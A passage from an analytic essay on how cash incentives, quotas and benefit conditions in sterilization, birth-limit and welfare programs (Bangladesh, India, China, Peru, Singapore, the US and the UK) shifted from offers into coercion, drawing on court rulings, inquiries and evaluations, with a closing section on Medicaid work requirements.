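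The main study of these payments is *The Promotion of Family Planning by Financial Payments* (1991), by John Cleland and Parker Mauldin. Its case-control design compared people who had undergone the operation with similar people who had not. Cleland and Mauldin examined whether clients gave informed consent, what motivated them, whether they had access to other methods, and whether they were satisfied afterwards (Mosley 2006, *Case Studies*). They concluded that most clients had made a considered and voluntary decision. Money contributed to many of these decisions but was the dominant motive for only a small minority.

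They were more critical of the fees for people who brought in clients, which had created a trade of unofficial agents with no reason to mention any method except sterilization. Bangladesh stopped paying agents in 1988, according to Rowlands and Regmi, but kept paying clients. It was still offering them 2,300 taka, about $28, when the Taipei Times (2017) reported on family planning in the refugee camps.

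A World Bank report quoted in *Population Patrol* found that the payment swayed a substantial minority of clients, and that men, the very poor and people in an economic crisis were overrepresented among them. This is compatible with Cleland and Mauldin's findings, since an average over all clients can look reassuring even when a desperate group among them is having the operation to get food. It also matches the economic model's prediction, because the people who responded to the money were those with the least outside income.

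The case-control study could not show how many births the payments prevented, because every eligible couple could claim them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Family planning program under fire in Bangladesh* credits the drive with cutting the birth rate from 43 per 1,000 people in 1980 to 32 in 1985. That is a before-and-after comparison, and the later record suggests that sterilization had a limited role. Fertility fell from more than six children per woman in the mid-1970s to 2.3 by 2014. By then 27% of married couples used the pill, 12% used injections, and fewer than 6% relied on sterilization, according to *The impact of unconditional cash and food assistance on contraceptive expenditure*. Health workers brought contraceptives to women's homes, which mattered because many women could not easily travel to a clinic.

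India still pays for sterilization. In a national survey described in *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*, 56% of sterilized women had received money, on average 3,100 rupees. In *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India*, Bansal, Dwivedi and Shirisha (2022) found that women who had received compensation were 33% less likely to report regret. However, public clinics pay most of their patients and private hospitals pay very few, so paid and unpaid women also tended to differ in where they were sterilized. The comparison also leaves out women who refused sterilization.

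Payments for smaller families may also have been aimed at the wrong cause of population growth. Gita Sen and Aditi Iyer, in *Incentives and disincentives*, cite a projection of India's growth between 1991 and 2101. The projection attributes about 70% of that growth to the large number of young people who would soon have children, 24% to births women did not want, and only 6% to a wish for large families. A payment meant to change how many children people want mainly addresses the last cause. It might also prompt some couples to prevent unwanted births, but contraception would do that without a payment.

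By the early 2000s, several Indian states had made access to anti-poverty schemes or health insurance depend on family size or sterilization. Sen and Iyer argue that this could be self-defeating, because girls' schooling, child survival and women's earnings help reduce births, and families who lost support would fare worse on all three.

### China's certificates and fees

From 1980, Chinese couples who pledged to have only one child could obtain a one-child certificate. In cities, it typically came with about 5 yuan a month until the child turned 14, along with preference in housing and schooling. The average urban worker then earned a little over 60 yuan a month. The penalties for having a second child without permission were far larger. Rowlands and Regmi report fines of 10% to 50% of a couple's annual income, payable for 5 to 14 years, for a total of between half a year's and seven years'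 income. An unregistered child could not use public schools or health services.

The Chinese Communist Party says that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births over 35 years, and demographers put the number at about half that. Much of the dispute is over which year to start from. Fertility fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1970 to 3.0 in 1980, and then to 1.5 in 2000. More than two-thirds of the fall came before the policy began, so anyone who compares 1970 with 2000 credits the policy with changes it cannot have caused.

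Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), whose work Rowlands and Regmi cite, found that fertility fell no further under the one-child policy than it would have if China had continued its program of the 1970s. They used synthetic control, a method that combines other countries in the proportions that best match one country's fertility before a policy, then uses the combination's later fertility to estimate what would have happened without the policy. The method depends on finding countries that resemble China, which is difficult when no other country had run a comparable campaign.

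The campaign of the 1970s promoted later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, and local officials had sterilization quotas. If repeated persuasion failed, they could send a mobile surgical team. In eight years, doctors performed more than 20 million female sterilizations and 13 million vasectomies. The earlier fall in births therefore does not show that people freely chose smaller families. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the stricter rules after 1980 caused much suffering and reduced births only slightly further.

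*Population Policies, Strategies for Fertility Control in*, an encyclopedia article, calls the Chinese policy the most restrictive in any country but "also the most fair", because nearly all couples faced the same limit, whereas officials in India's program singled out groups for pressure. The fairness claim has some merit, since a fine set as a share of income burdens rich and poor more evenly than a flat payment does. But the article also reports that couples who could afford the fine often got permission for a second child. Poor farmers, who depended on sons for labor and support in old age, had more to lose from having only one child. Girls were harmed most, since many parents aborted female fetuses to ensure that their one child was a boy. Rowlands and Regmi give an estimate of more than 20 million missing girls by 2010.

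### Sen's comparison with Kerala

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that China could have reduced births without compulsion. His main example was Kerala, a poor state in southern India with unusually high female literacy and good public health services. He also pointed to neighboring Tamil Nadu.

| Place | Children per woman, 1979 | Children per woman, 1991 | Fall |
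|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 | 37% |

Sen argued that women choose to have fewer children when they are educated, have paid work and can expect their children to survive. He noted that China had also expanded schooling, health care and women's employment, and thought these explained part of its decline in fertility.

One objection is that Kerala, though it set no legal limit on births, used some of the practices that Sen criticized. Nearly 100,000 men had vasectomies there in 1970, in three camps over 85 days, and Rowlands and Regmi consider their consent largely invalid. A news item reprinted in the FMES Institute's *A Bizarre Medley 179* describes a later two-month campaign in which the state offered women 170 rupees and men 155 to be sterilized, paid a fee to the person who brought them, and promised a foreign tour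 to the head of the district with the most operations.

Another objection is that Sen compared Kerala, the most successful of India's large states, with the average for all of China. India as a whole had 2.4 children per woman in 2015, when China had 1.6, although both had started from about six. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of literacy from other differences, such as Kerala's history of social reform or the many men who left to work in the Gulf. Kerala's schools had taken generations to build, so a government that wanted fewer births within ten years could not simply copy the state.

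Sen's comparison is still useful as a counterexample. If Kerala's fertility rate fell to 1.8 births per woman without a legal limit on births, then a poor society does not need such a limit to fall below replacement. The comparison cannot show how many births China's policy prevented, or how much literacy alone would have reduced them.

### Benefit limits in the United States and Britain

Rich countries have mostly used a different policy, which gives families on benefits no extra money for another child. New Jersey adopted the first American family cap in 1992. A mother with one child received $322 a month in cash aid. A second birth would previously have raised this to $424, but under the cap she still received $322, or 24% less. About half the states adopted similar rules.

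New Jersey also ran a randomized trial, which is rare for a rule about births. Rutgers University researchers compared families under the cap with a control group whose benefits still rose. They found roughly a tenth fewer births under the cap, and more abortions among women new to welfare. But many women in the control group believed the cap applied to them, much as parents in Morocco misunderstood their program's rules, so the two groups differed less than intended. A similar evaluation in Arkansas found no effect.

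In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits programs for the US Congress, reviewed research on family caps and could not conclude that they reduced births. The economist Melissa Kearney later used the different dates on which states adopted caps to compare births in states with and without them, and found no decline. The GAO also found that in an average month of 2000, caps reduced benefits by about a fifth for about 108,000 families in twenty states. New Jersey repealed its cap in 2020.

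Britain applied the same idea to more people. For children born from April 2017, families could no longer claim the means-tested payment for a third or later child, then worth up to £2,780 a year. That was about a tenth of the median household's income and a much larger share of a poor family's. Ministers said families on benefits should face the same choices as families who lived on wages alone, so a fall in births was not the only test of the policy.

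Reader, Portes and Patrick (2022), in *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?*, estimated that the UK's two-child limit prevented about 5,600 births a year, around 1% of the total. They combined three comparisons: births before and after the limit, births to poorer and better-off women, and third or later births against first and second ones. This kept a general fall in fertility, which would affect all these groups, from being mistaken for an effect of the limit.

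By April 2025, about 1.7 million children lived in households affected by the UK's two-child limit. Even if the limit had prevented 5,600 births in every year since 2017, the total would be fewer than 50,000, compared with 1.7 million children in poorer homes. Most of those children's parents had not changed their plans, perhaps because they did not know the rule, because the pregnancy was unplanned, or because they were earning enough when the child was born and lost a job afterwards. The possibility of later job loss matters for an automated economy because a parent cannot comply in advance with a condition that will apply only after a layoff.

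In its November 2025 budget, the British government announced that it would remove the two-child limit on universal credit, the main means-tested benefit, in April 2026. The benefit would then cover every child, including those born since 2017, although a separate cap on a household's total benefits would remain. The government expected the change to lift 450,000 children out of poverty by 2029–30, at a cost of about £3 billion a year.

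### Governments that now pay for births

Singapore reversed its policy in March 1987, 18 years after introducing its first penalties. Goh Chok Tong, the deputy prime minister, was alarmed by the aging of the population and warned that the number of young people for every old person would fall from nine to two by 2030, according to *Population Position Paper 1988* by AWARE, a Singaporean women's organization. The new slogan was "have three, or more (children) if you can afford it". The government moved housing and school priority from families with two children to families with three, and required women with fewer than three to have counseling before sterilization. Poorer couples with little education could still get housing grants and bursaries for stopping at two.

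Births in Singapore rose from about 44,000 in 1987 to nearly 53,000 in 1988. But 1988 was a Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese families consider lucky for a birth, so a before-and-after comparison could overstate the effect of policy. Fertility soon began falling again, and it continued to fall after the government started paying cash grants to new parents in 2001. The latest package adds S$5,000 toward medical costs for a third or later child and S$1,000 a year in household credits from age one to six, according to Asia News Network's *Will Singapore’s new Large Families Scheme spur more couples*. Singapore's fertility rate has been below one child per woman since 2023.

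China took longer to reverse its policy of limiting births. It allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but annual births fell from 18 million in 2016 to 12 million in 2020 and have been below 10 million since 2022. In 1980, a certificate for stopping at one child was worth about 8% of an urban wage. In 2025, to encourage births, China introduced a payment for young children equal to roughly 9% of average disposable income per person.

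A government can reverse a population policy in a few months, after many people have made permanent decisions to comply with it. Doctors in Singapore sterilized about 112,000 women between 1970 and 1986. A woman who accepted the operation at 28 in 1976, the peak year, was 39 when the government began to favor families with three children. Sterilization had earned her priority for a school place under the old rule, but she could not qualify under the new one. In China, some parents who kept to the one-child limit have since lost their only child and have nobody to support them in old age.

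Reversals show that a goal about births can expire well before the people it affected reach old age. They do not prove that the original goal was foolish, since Singapore in 1965 had high unemployment and a population growing by about 2.5% a year. If a lifelong income depended on having few children, the payer would have two bad choices once the goal expired. It could keep paying for conduct it no longer wanted, as China has done since 2004 with small pensions for rural parents who kept to the birth limit, or it could break its promise to people who had relied on it. Limiting the promise to a fixed number of years would avoid this problem, but recipients would be giving up children permanently in exchange for a temporary income.

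## Court and inquiry records: how incentives became compulsion

Courts and commissions of inquiry in India, the United States and Peru have taken evidence on whether people freely agreed to be sterilized, which birth statistics do not record. In India and Peru, officials first offered money or gifts for sterilization and later threatened people who declined. In the United States, some doctors told patients that their welfare depended on sterilization, although no law made it a condition.

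### India before and during the Emergency

By the mid-1960s India was paying people to accept sterilization and setting national targets for the number of operations. Rowlands and Regmi give targets of 1.38 million for 1966–67 and 4.51 million for 1970–71. Doctors who operated in the mass vasectomy camps earned a fee. By 1973 the program had recorded 11.2 million vasectomies and 3.1 million female sterilizations. Most of the men sterilized were poor and illiterate and came from the Scheduled Castes, the groups at the bottom of the caste order.

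If an official only offers money, the number of operations depends on how many people accept it. Once a superior sets the number, the official has to find that many people, and may do so by means other than payment.

During the Emergency, which began in June 1975, the prime minister's son Sanjay Gandhi drove the campaign. After his mother lost the 1977 election, the new government appointed a commission of inquiry under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice. India's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Data on Sterilization* (2025), gives the commission's figures for every state. They include the following:

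| State or territory | Sterilizations, 1975–76 | Central target, 1976–77 | Sterilizations, 1976–77 | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% |
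| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |

The central government's targets alone cannot explain these totals, since doctors in Delhi performed almost five times as many operations as their target required. Several state governments had set higher targets of their own and competed for the Gandhis' favor. Kerala and Tamil Nadu, the two Indian states in Sen's comparison, stayed close to their targets.

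State governments passed the numbers down to districts, which passed them to schoolteachers, police and clerks, few of whom had any medical role. The commission heard that officials had withheld salaries from staff who brought in too few people or who had several children and refused the operation themselves. In some places a family could not get a ration card, a licence or a housing plot without a sterilization certificate. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar in Haryana, took the men away and had many of them sterilized.

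A worker told the anthropologist Emma Tarlo that officers would let him keep his job only if he was sterilised. "I didn't have time to think," he said (quoted in *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past*, The Week, 2025). Amina Hasan, 83, of Aligarh, remembers men hiding in fields and wells when officials came. The worker's wage was already his, so the officers' condition was a threat under both Nozick's and Wertheimer's definitions.

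In the part of Delhi that Tarlo studied, residents could secure a housing plot either by accepting sterilization or by finding another person who would, and some paid poorer people to take their place. People were still using others to meet sterilization conditions after the Emergency. In *The ethical implications of the targeted population programme proposed by the UPA*, Abhijit Das (2005) mentions a case in which five men were drugged and sterilized so that someone could obtain a gun licence. Any payer who rewards people for finding others to accept sterilization, without checking how they found them, creates a market of this kind.

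The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilized. The deaths amount to about 16 for every 100,000 operations over the two years. That rate is high for a campaign in which three-quarters of the patients in the peak year were men, since a vasectomy is a minor procedure. Some of these deaths may have had other causes, but many families may never have reported a death.

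Vasectomies fell from 6.2 million in 1976–77 to about half a million in 1978. The drop is the nearest thing to a measure of how many men had been unwilling, but it probably overstates the number, because anger at the campaign also deterred men who might otherwise have agreed.

### Chhattisgarh and the Supreme Court

Later Indian governments shifted the focus of sterilization from men to women. By 2015–16, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, 36% of women relied on female sterilization and 0.3% on a partner's vasectomy. In 1996 the government announced it would work without targets, but Rowlands and Regmi report that village health workers kept meeting quotas under other names.

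In November 2014 a surgeon in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh sterilized 83 women at a single camp in a few hours. Thirteen of the women sterilized in the drive died. Women's eNews' *Paying Women Off Is Lousy Development Strategy* reports that the women received about $10 each. *Mistreatment and Coercion* (2018), a study of the program by the Indian legal aid organization SLIC, lists the camps, the targets and a lack of informed consent among violations across the country.

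The Chhattisgarh women do not seem to have faced threats like those of 1976. The surgeon and the organizers were the ones under pressure to meet a quota, and they cut the time and care each patient received. A person who accepts a payment without being threatened can therefore still be harmed by the quota behind it.

The Supreme Court was already considering a petition by Devika Biswas, a health activist, about a camp in Bihar where one surgeon had sterilized 53 women in a school in about two hours. The health ministry had recorded 1,434 deaths related to sterilization between 2003 and 2012. In September 2016 the court ordered an end to the camps within three years and ruled that targets must not lead to coercion. It also found the program's focus on women discriminatory, but left the payments in place.

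### United States: threats that no law authorized

In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilization of two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother could not read. She signed with an X, expecting her daughters to get contraceptive injections, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Sterilization Abuse*. The center sued on the sisters' behalf.

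Judge Gerhard Gesell decided the case, *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), together with a suit by the National Welfare Rights Organization. He put the number of poor people sterilized under federal programs at 100,000 to 150,000 a year, and found undisputed evidence that an "indefinite number" of them had agreed under threat of losing welfare benefits. In his opinion (reproduced on the legal database CounselStack), he identified Medicaid patients in childbirth as the most frequent targets. The doctor of one plaintiff, Mrs. Waters, refused to treat her unless she agreed to be sterilized after the birth.

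Congress had never made benefits conditional on sterilization, so these threats had no legal basis. They worked because patients believed them, and a patient who believed a threat was under as much pressure as if it had been real. Patients did not know that Congress had set no such condition, and they assumed the doctor or project worker spoke for the government that paid their benefits. A woman in labor also had no time to check.

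Gesell concluded that even a fully informed patient cannot consent voluntarily under pressure from a doctor. He ordered officials to tell every patient at the outset that they would not lose federal benefits for refusing sterilization, according to Who Built America?'s *Welfare Activists Win Sterilization Case*.

In Puerto Rico, coercion involved refusing medical care rather than threatening to withdraw benefits. Rowlands and Regmi describe an unofficial policy at the Presbyterian Hospital of turning away women in labor who already had three or more children unless they agreed to sterilization. By 1968, 34% of women on the island aged 15 to 49 who were married or living with a partner had been sterilized. Some had wanted the operation, and others did not understand what had happened to them.

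In December 1990, the US government approved Norplant, an implant that prevented pregnancy for about five years. Within months, members of several state legislatures had suggested using it to reduce births to mothers on welfare. A bill in Kansas would have paid a woman $500 for having it inserted and $50 for each year she kept it. Other bills would have openly required the implant as a condition of benefits, the kind of condition Gesell had forbidden doctors to imply. None of the bills became law.

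Under the Kansas bill, a woman who declined would have kept her ordinary benefits, so it was an offer. The mandatory versions were threats, because they would have taken away money she already lived on. Norplant was reversible, which supporters could cite as an advantage over sterilization, but only if a clinician would remove the implant. Some women later had difficulty finding one who would. A recipient who could not afford the removal, or who would lose benefits by having it, could not in practice reverse the procedure.

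Private payers have made similar offers. The Women's eNews article cites the philosopher Michael Sandel's account of payments to American women with drug addictions who agree to be sterilized. An organization funded by donations has no power over a woman's other income, so it can tempt her but cannot threaten to stop her benefits.

### Peru: a campaign with a consent form

Peru has the fullest record, because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights examined the ministry's memoranda. Its judgment, *Caso Ramos Durand y otros Vs. Perú* (2025), concerns the National Program of Reproductive Health and Family Planning, which Alberto Fujimori's government ran from 1996 to 2000. Officially, the program widened access to contraception, but several of its goals were percentages of women to reach. One was that every patient who gave birth or had an abortion in a public facility should start a contraceptive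 method before leaving.

In 1997 the health minister sent the president regular reports on expected monthly averages and on the "production" of sterilizations. In one of them he wrote that the pace should at least hold from July to November, because December was a slow month. Staff lower down received the same goals as personal duties:

- An undated notice to health workers in Huancavelica told permanent staff to bring in two patients a month for sterilization, and other staff three. It explained that there would be no fee per patient because the task was compulsory. Staff would instead earn certificates that counted toward their careers, and health posts would compete for prizes, including one for the lowest cost.
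- A memorandum of October 1997 in Piura ordered an employee to bring in two patients that month. Otherwise the employee's superiors would report the failure so that the ministry could cancel the contract.

In March 1998 the ministry assured the ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against the state, that it had not set quotas for individual staff or threatened anyone's contract. A ministry memorandum written five months earlier contradicts this.

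If a rural health post has five staff who must each bring in two or three women a month, it needs 120 to 180 operations a year. In a district with 400 women of childbearing age, the post would soon run out of women who want the operation. Staff who want to keep their jobs would then have to change the minds of women who don't, and the Huancavelica notice set no limit on how they could do it.

Many of them used food. Newspapers reported in December 1997 that women had accepted the operation in return for something to eat. A Catholic bishops' report described a health fair in Ancash where women underwent surgery on the promise of food, and a town where the promised goods included four kilos of wheat, soy and oil. A woman who turned down these gifts lost nothing she already had. But a community leader said that at farm fairs nurses waited at the door of the truck that brought people in from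 distant villages, and that women who refused the operation lost part of the ration they were already receiving from a state nutrition program for families at high risk. One woman told the ombudsman that staff had told her, "we are not going to give you food".

The manual for Peru's program included a consent form in which the patient declared that the operation was permanent, that temporary methods existed, and that she could change her mind without losing the right to other services. The last clause is close to the warning that Gesell had ordered in 1974. The ombudsman examined 90 sterilizations performed after the manual came into force and found the current form in 19 of them. It was complete in 11 of those. Of 56 women interviewed, 35 said they had signed some authorization. Two of the 35 signed after the operation, and six signed under pressure or without knowing what they were signing.

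Celia Ramos was 34 and had three daughters when she went to a health post in June 1997 for dental treatment. Nurses then visited her home repeatedly. Her eldest daughter told the court that her mother did not want the sterilisation operation and sometimes said she was out to avoid them. On 1 July Ramos signed a paper that mentioned a risk to her health in another pregnancy. The court found no examination to support this, and the paper left out the manual's clause on other services. Two days later she was the fourteenth of fifteen women due for surgery in one converted room, where each operation took about twenty minutes. She had a severe allergic reaction, the post lacked the equipment to treat it, and she died on 22 July.

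The court held that this was forced sterilization despite the signature. It found that officials who received incentives for "capturing" women had pressured them to accept the operation, in some cases by linking it to food programs. It also found that the policy came from the highest levels of the state. Under the court's standard, consent is invalid if staff obtain it through pressure or without adequate information, so the judges did not need to decide whether Ramos had been owed anything.

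The court's finding matched an earlier ruling by the United Nations committee on discrimination against women, which upheld a complaint by five women in October 2024. The women described coercion, pressure or deception at clinics, according to the committee's press release in Scoop's *Peru* (2024). The committee saw the policy as discrimination based on sex, rural origin and poverty together, according to LSE's *Maria Elena Carbajal et al v Peru*.

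The court issued its judgment in November 2025 and published it in March 2026. Newsday (2026) calls it the court's first ruling on forced sterilization in Peru. The court expressly forbade Peru to apply time limits, but on 22 October 2026 Peruvian prosecutors closed their investigation because too much time had passed. Jara (2026), in *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*, reports that the same prosecutors accepted that the operations had been systematic in 22 of the country's 24 departments and amounted to a crime against humanity. Their 6,100-page file named 4,172 victims and 52 suspects.

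*Peru* (Amnesty International USA, 2026) traces the closure of the forced sterilizations case to a 2024 law that allows time limits on prosecuting even crimes against humanity if they took place before July 2002. On 4 December the Inter-American Commission, which refers cases to the Inter-American Court, asked Peru to reverse the decision, according to *Cidh exige revertir el archivo del caso de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* (Eljuri, 2026).

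### Bangladesh: relief food and the recruiter's fee

Bangladesh has no comparable judgment or commission. The campaigners Betsy Hartmann and Hilary Standing reported in the 1980s that after the 1984 floods some local officials had withheld relief wheat from women who refused sterilization. Other critics pointed out that operations rose in the lean months before the harvest, when laborers had no work. Both claims are plausible, and the second agrees with the World Bank's finding that people in an economic crisis were overrepresented among sterilization clients. Neither shows that the central government ordered officials to make relief conditional on sterilization.

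The seasonal pattern could have arisen without wrongdoing by any official, because the payment stayed the same while laborers' outside income fell. If outside income drops from $100 a month to $10, the largest burden a person will accept for a $6 payment rises eightfold, from about 0.06 to 0.47 on the model's scale. An administrator who wanted more operations could get them by running the campaign when outside income was low.

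The problem with the agents' fees, which the government dropped in 1988, is better documented. Rowlands and Regmi consider compensation for clients' travel and lost wages harmless, but think fees for recruiting clients can be coercive.

### The mechanisms that recur

Six features appear again and again in these records. No single case shows all of them equally clearly.

| Mechanism | Where it appears | How it works |
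|---|---|---|
| Quotas on staff | India, Peru | Employees who may lose pay or a contract pass the threat on to the public |
| Fees or prizes for recruiters | Bangladesh, Peru, India | The recruiter gains from a yes, whatever the reason for it |
| Unrelated benefits made conditional | India (jobs, rations, licences), United States (welfare, medical care), Peru (food) | Refusing costs people something they already had |
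| Offers timed to hunger or urgent need | Bangladesh (reported), Peru, United States (childbirth) | Outside income or time to decide is at its lowest |
| An irreversible act | All four countries | Later regret, or a change of policy, cannot undo it |
| No appeal that works | India during the Emergency, Peru | Nobody stops the official who goes too far |

India and Peru passed through much the same stages:

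1. The state offers a payment or a gift, and people who want the operation take it.
2. A ministry sets a number and shares it out among its employees.
3. Volunteers become scarce, but the number stays the same or rises.
4. Employees start to use whatever else the state controls, such as wages, rations or medical care.
5. People who still refuse face harassment, deception or force, and have nobody to complain to.

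The second and third stages seem to matter most. Singapore tied housing and school priority to sterilization for years, a clear use of unrelated benefits to encourage an irreversible act, yet its record contains nothing like Uttawar. In Yap's account, the program's rules applied to clients, and staff had little to lose if a couple declined. China's local officials, by contrast, had quotas in the 1970s and resorted to force. As late as 2010, Rowlands and Regmi report, about 600 officials in the Chinese city of Puning detained 1,377 women or their relatives in a twenty-day campaign, and most of the women targeted eventually gave in. These cases are too few to prove that quotas cause force, and the Chinese and Indian governments of the time also tolerated little dissent. The American cases suggest that threats can occur without quotas, since the doctors in *Relf* seem to have acted largely on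 their own views about poor mothers.

The worst abuses therefore came from officials and staff who had to obtain a set number of acceptances, and had little to do with the size of the payment. A ministry could double the payment to clients with little danger, but even a modest payment is dangerous when staff have a monthly quota to meet. Cash payments and threats could exist side by side in India because officials used payments to meet part of the quota and threats to meet the rest.

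The threats were powerful because the state controlled many unrelated benefits. An employer, shopkeeper or charity could have refused one thing to a man in Haryana in 1976, but the state could refuse him a salary, a ration card, a licence and a plot of land, and its officials kept the records that proved whether he had complied. Conditions can also spread without a decision by the legislature. The article in Women's eNews mentions that officials in some conditional cash programs have made women march in political parades to get their money. It gives no details, so it shows only that the problem is not limited to sterilization.

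An appeal could interrupt the sequence at any stage. In the United States, a welfare rights organization and a legal charity sued the government and obtained a judgment within about a year of the Relf sisters' operation. In Peru, the husband of Celia Ramos filed a complaint three days after her death. Prosecutors closed it that December, after an inconclusive exhumation and a private settlement that the international court considered unlawful in such a case. The court's official summary, *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026), describes the 23 years the later investigation had taken as excessive. In April 2025 Peru also made it a serious offense to use foreign aid money to support legal action against the state, a change that threatened the organization representing her family. In India, the Emergency had suspended ordinary legal protection, and people had to wait for an election.

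### How often incentives stayed voluntary

Court files cannot show how often a payment turns into compulsion, because courts hear cases when somebody complains and governments appoint commissions after scandals. Rowlands and Regmi say they selected countries partly because of reports of coercion. They note that 84 countries have policies to lower fertility, but nobody has counted how many of those countries paid people to accept sterilization or contraception, or how many of the programs that paid ever threatened anyone. Those counts matter because coercion in three programs out of five would justify banning such payments, while coercion in three out of fifty would suggest regulating them.

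The records can also understate coercion, because frightened people often do not complain. When the new Indian government announced its inquiry, a statement to the Parliament of India (1977) said that most people had probably "suffered in silence". In 2025 a member of parliament asked how many of the Emergency's sterilizations had been voluntary and how many forced. The Home Ministry gave the total numbers of sterilizations, deaths and complaints, but not that breakdown.

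Estimates of the number of victims in Peru vary widely. Prosecutors identified 1,715 probable victims in 2020 and 4,172 by 2026. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru* reports almost 7,000 forced sterilizations and finds that medical records for 59% of tubal ligations lacked complete evidence of consent. Jara treats more than 300,000 women, nearly everyone sterilized, as victims. The lowest figure is about 0.5% of all those sterilized.

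These figures measure different things. The prosecutors counted the women they could name. The missing forms show that staff kept poor records, which is itself a violation but does not prove that a particular woman was unwilling. The total is also uncertain, because the judgment attributes the 314,605 operations on women to the program in one place and to the whole of the 1990s in another. A third of the 56 women the ombudsman interviewed said the method had been imposed on them, but the interviews came out of an investigation of complaints, so that share cannot be generalized to the other women.

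For India, Rowlands and Regmi cite an estimate that as many as one in three sterilized women did not give valid consent. This is probably the best available figure for a national program that pays clients, but it includes women who wanted the operation and were not told enough about its risks or alternatives. The payment may not have influenced many of those women's decisions.

Bangladesh offers the strongest evidence that a paid program can stay mostly voluntary, but Cleland and Mauldin's favorable findings about clients' decisions cover only one country in one period. Similar surveys of ordinary clients, conducted by outsiders while the programs were running, would have shown the Indian and Peruvian governments much sooner what the courts eventually found.

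## Administrative data on work requirements and sanctions

Benefit agencies keep records on everyone they pay, while courts mostly hear from people who complain. By combining those records with wage data or surveys, researchers can also follow people who lost support without complaining. The conditions studied are the most common ones in rich countries: working, looking for work, and attending appointments.

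### Arkansas: losing coverage while complying

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to make Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, depend on work. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on work, job search, training or community service, or show that they were exempt, for example because of a disability or a child in their care. They had to report online every month unless the state could use its own data to confirm their hours or exemption. Anyone who failed to comply or report in any three months of a year lost coverage. By the time a federal judge halted the program in spring 2019, 18,000 people had lost coverage.

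Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed 5,955 low-income adults by telephone, about half in late 2016 and half in late 2018. They compared the age group subject to Arkansas's work requirement with younger and older Arkansans, and then compared that difference with the same difference in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, which had no such requirement in force. Relative to the comparison groups, coverage through Medicaid or the subsidized insurance marketplace fell by 13.2 percentage points, and the share without any insurance rose by 7.1 points. Employment did not change measurably. The estimate was a fall of 1.1 points, but the data were also compatible with a rise of up to 6.5 points.

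The rule could do little to raise employment, because nearly 97% of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. In late 2018, 3.9% neither met the requirement nor qualified for an exemption. The survey covered an age group of about 140,000 low-income adults, so roughly 5,500 were out of compliance. Even if all of them lost coverage, they would account for less than a third of the 18,000 people who did. The other 12,500 or so must have been working, looking for work, ill, caring for someone or otherwise within the rules.

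This estimate depends on what people told an interviewer, and only 14% of those contacted completed the survey. Some may have overstated their work. But even if the true share out of compliance were twice as high, about 7,000 of the people who lost coverage would still have been in compliance.

The survey also suggests how this happened. A third of the target group with Medicaid or marketplace coverage had heard nothing about the requirement, and 44% of the wider group were unsure whether it applied to them. Only half of the people the state had told to report did so regularly. Some had no internet access. Twenty-two respondents had not reported because they thought they fell short of the requirement, but their other answers indicated that all 22 met it.

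Arkansas removed people only after three failures, which should protect anyone who slips occasionally. If a random 2% of the people who met the requirement failed to get a report accepted each month, only about one in 650 would fail three times in a year. The actual losses were far larger because people faced the same obstacles every month, such as having no internet access or never having heard of the rule.

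*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, by Sommers, Chen and colleagues, reports a second survey, conducted after the judge's decision, of 2,706 adults in the same four states. The survey again found no gain in employment, but a rise in medical debt, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *More Evidence Medicaid Work Requirements Don’t Actually Work* (2020). The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank more sympathetic to work requirements, compared hospital records on either side of the rule's age limits. It found no detectable effect on preventable hospital stays or emergency visits, and it limits this conclusion to the short run. The two findings are compatible, since a few months without insurance may cost a person money before it damages their health.

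Arkansas later wrote a milder rule. According to *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?*, people who did not meet it would move from a private managed plan to ordinary Medicaid instead of losing coverage.

### Georgia and the new federal requirement

Georgia attached its requirement to a new program, Pathways to Coverage. Since July 2023, it has offered Medicaid to adults below the poverty line who did not previously qualify, if they document 80 hours of activity a month. The state expected at least 25,000 people to join in the first year, but a little over 4,000 did. Compared with what these people had before, Georgia made them an offer, whereas Arkansas threatened to take away coverage that people already had. The harm from Georgia's condition is also harder to see, because people who never get past the application are not counted as losing coverage. Low enrollment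 may reflect the paperwork, poor publicity or a lack of qualifying activity, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law passed in July 2025, extends the requirement to most of the country. From January 2027, adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the Medicaid expansion must show that they work, train or do community service for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children under 14 and people with serious health problems are exempt. Applicants must prove their activity before they enroll, as in Georgia, and enrollees must prove it at least every six months. The Congressional Budget Office expected the requirement to leave about five million more people uninsured by 2034.

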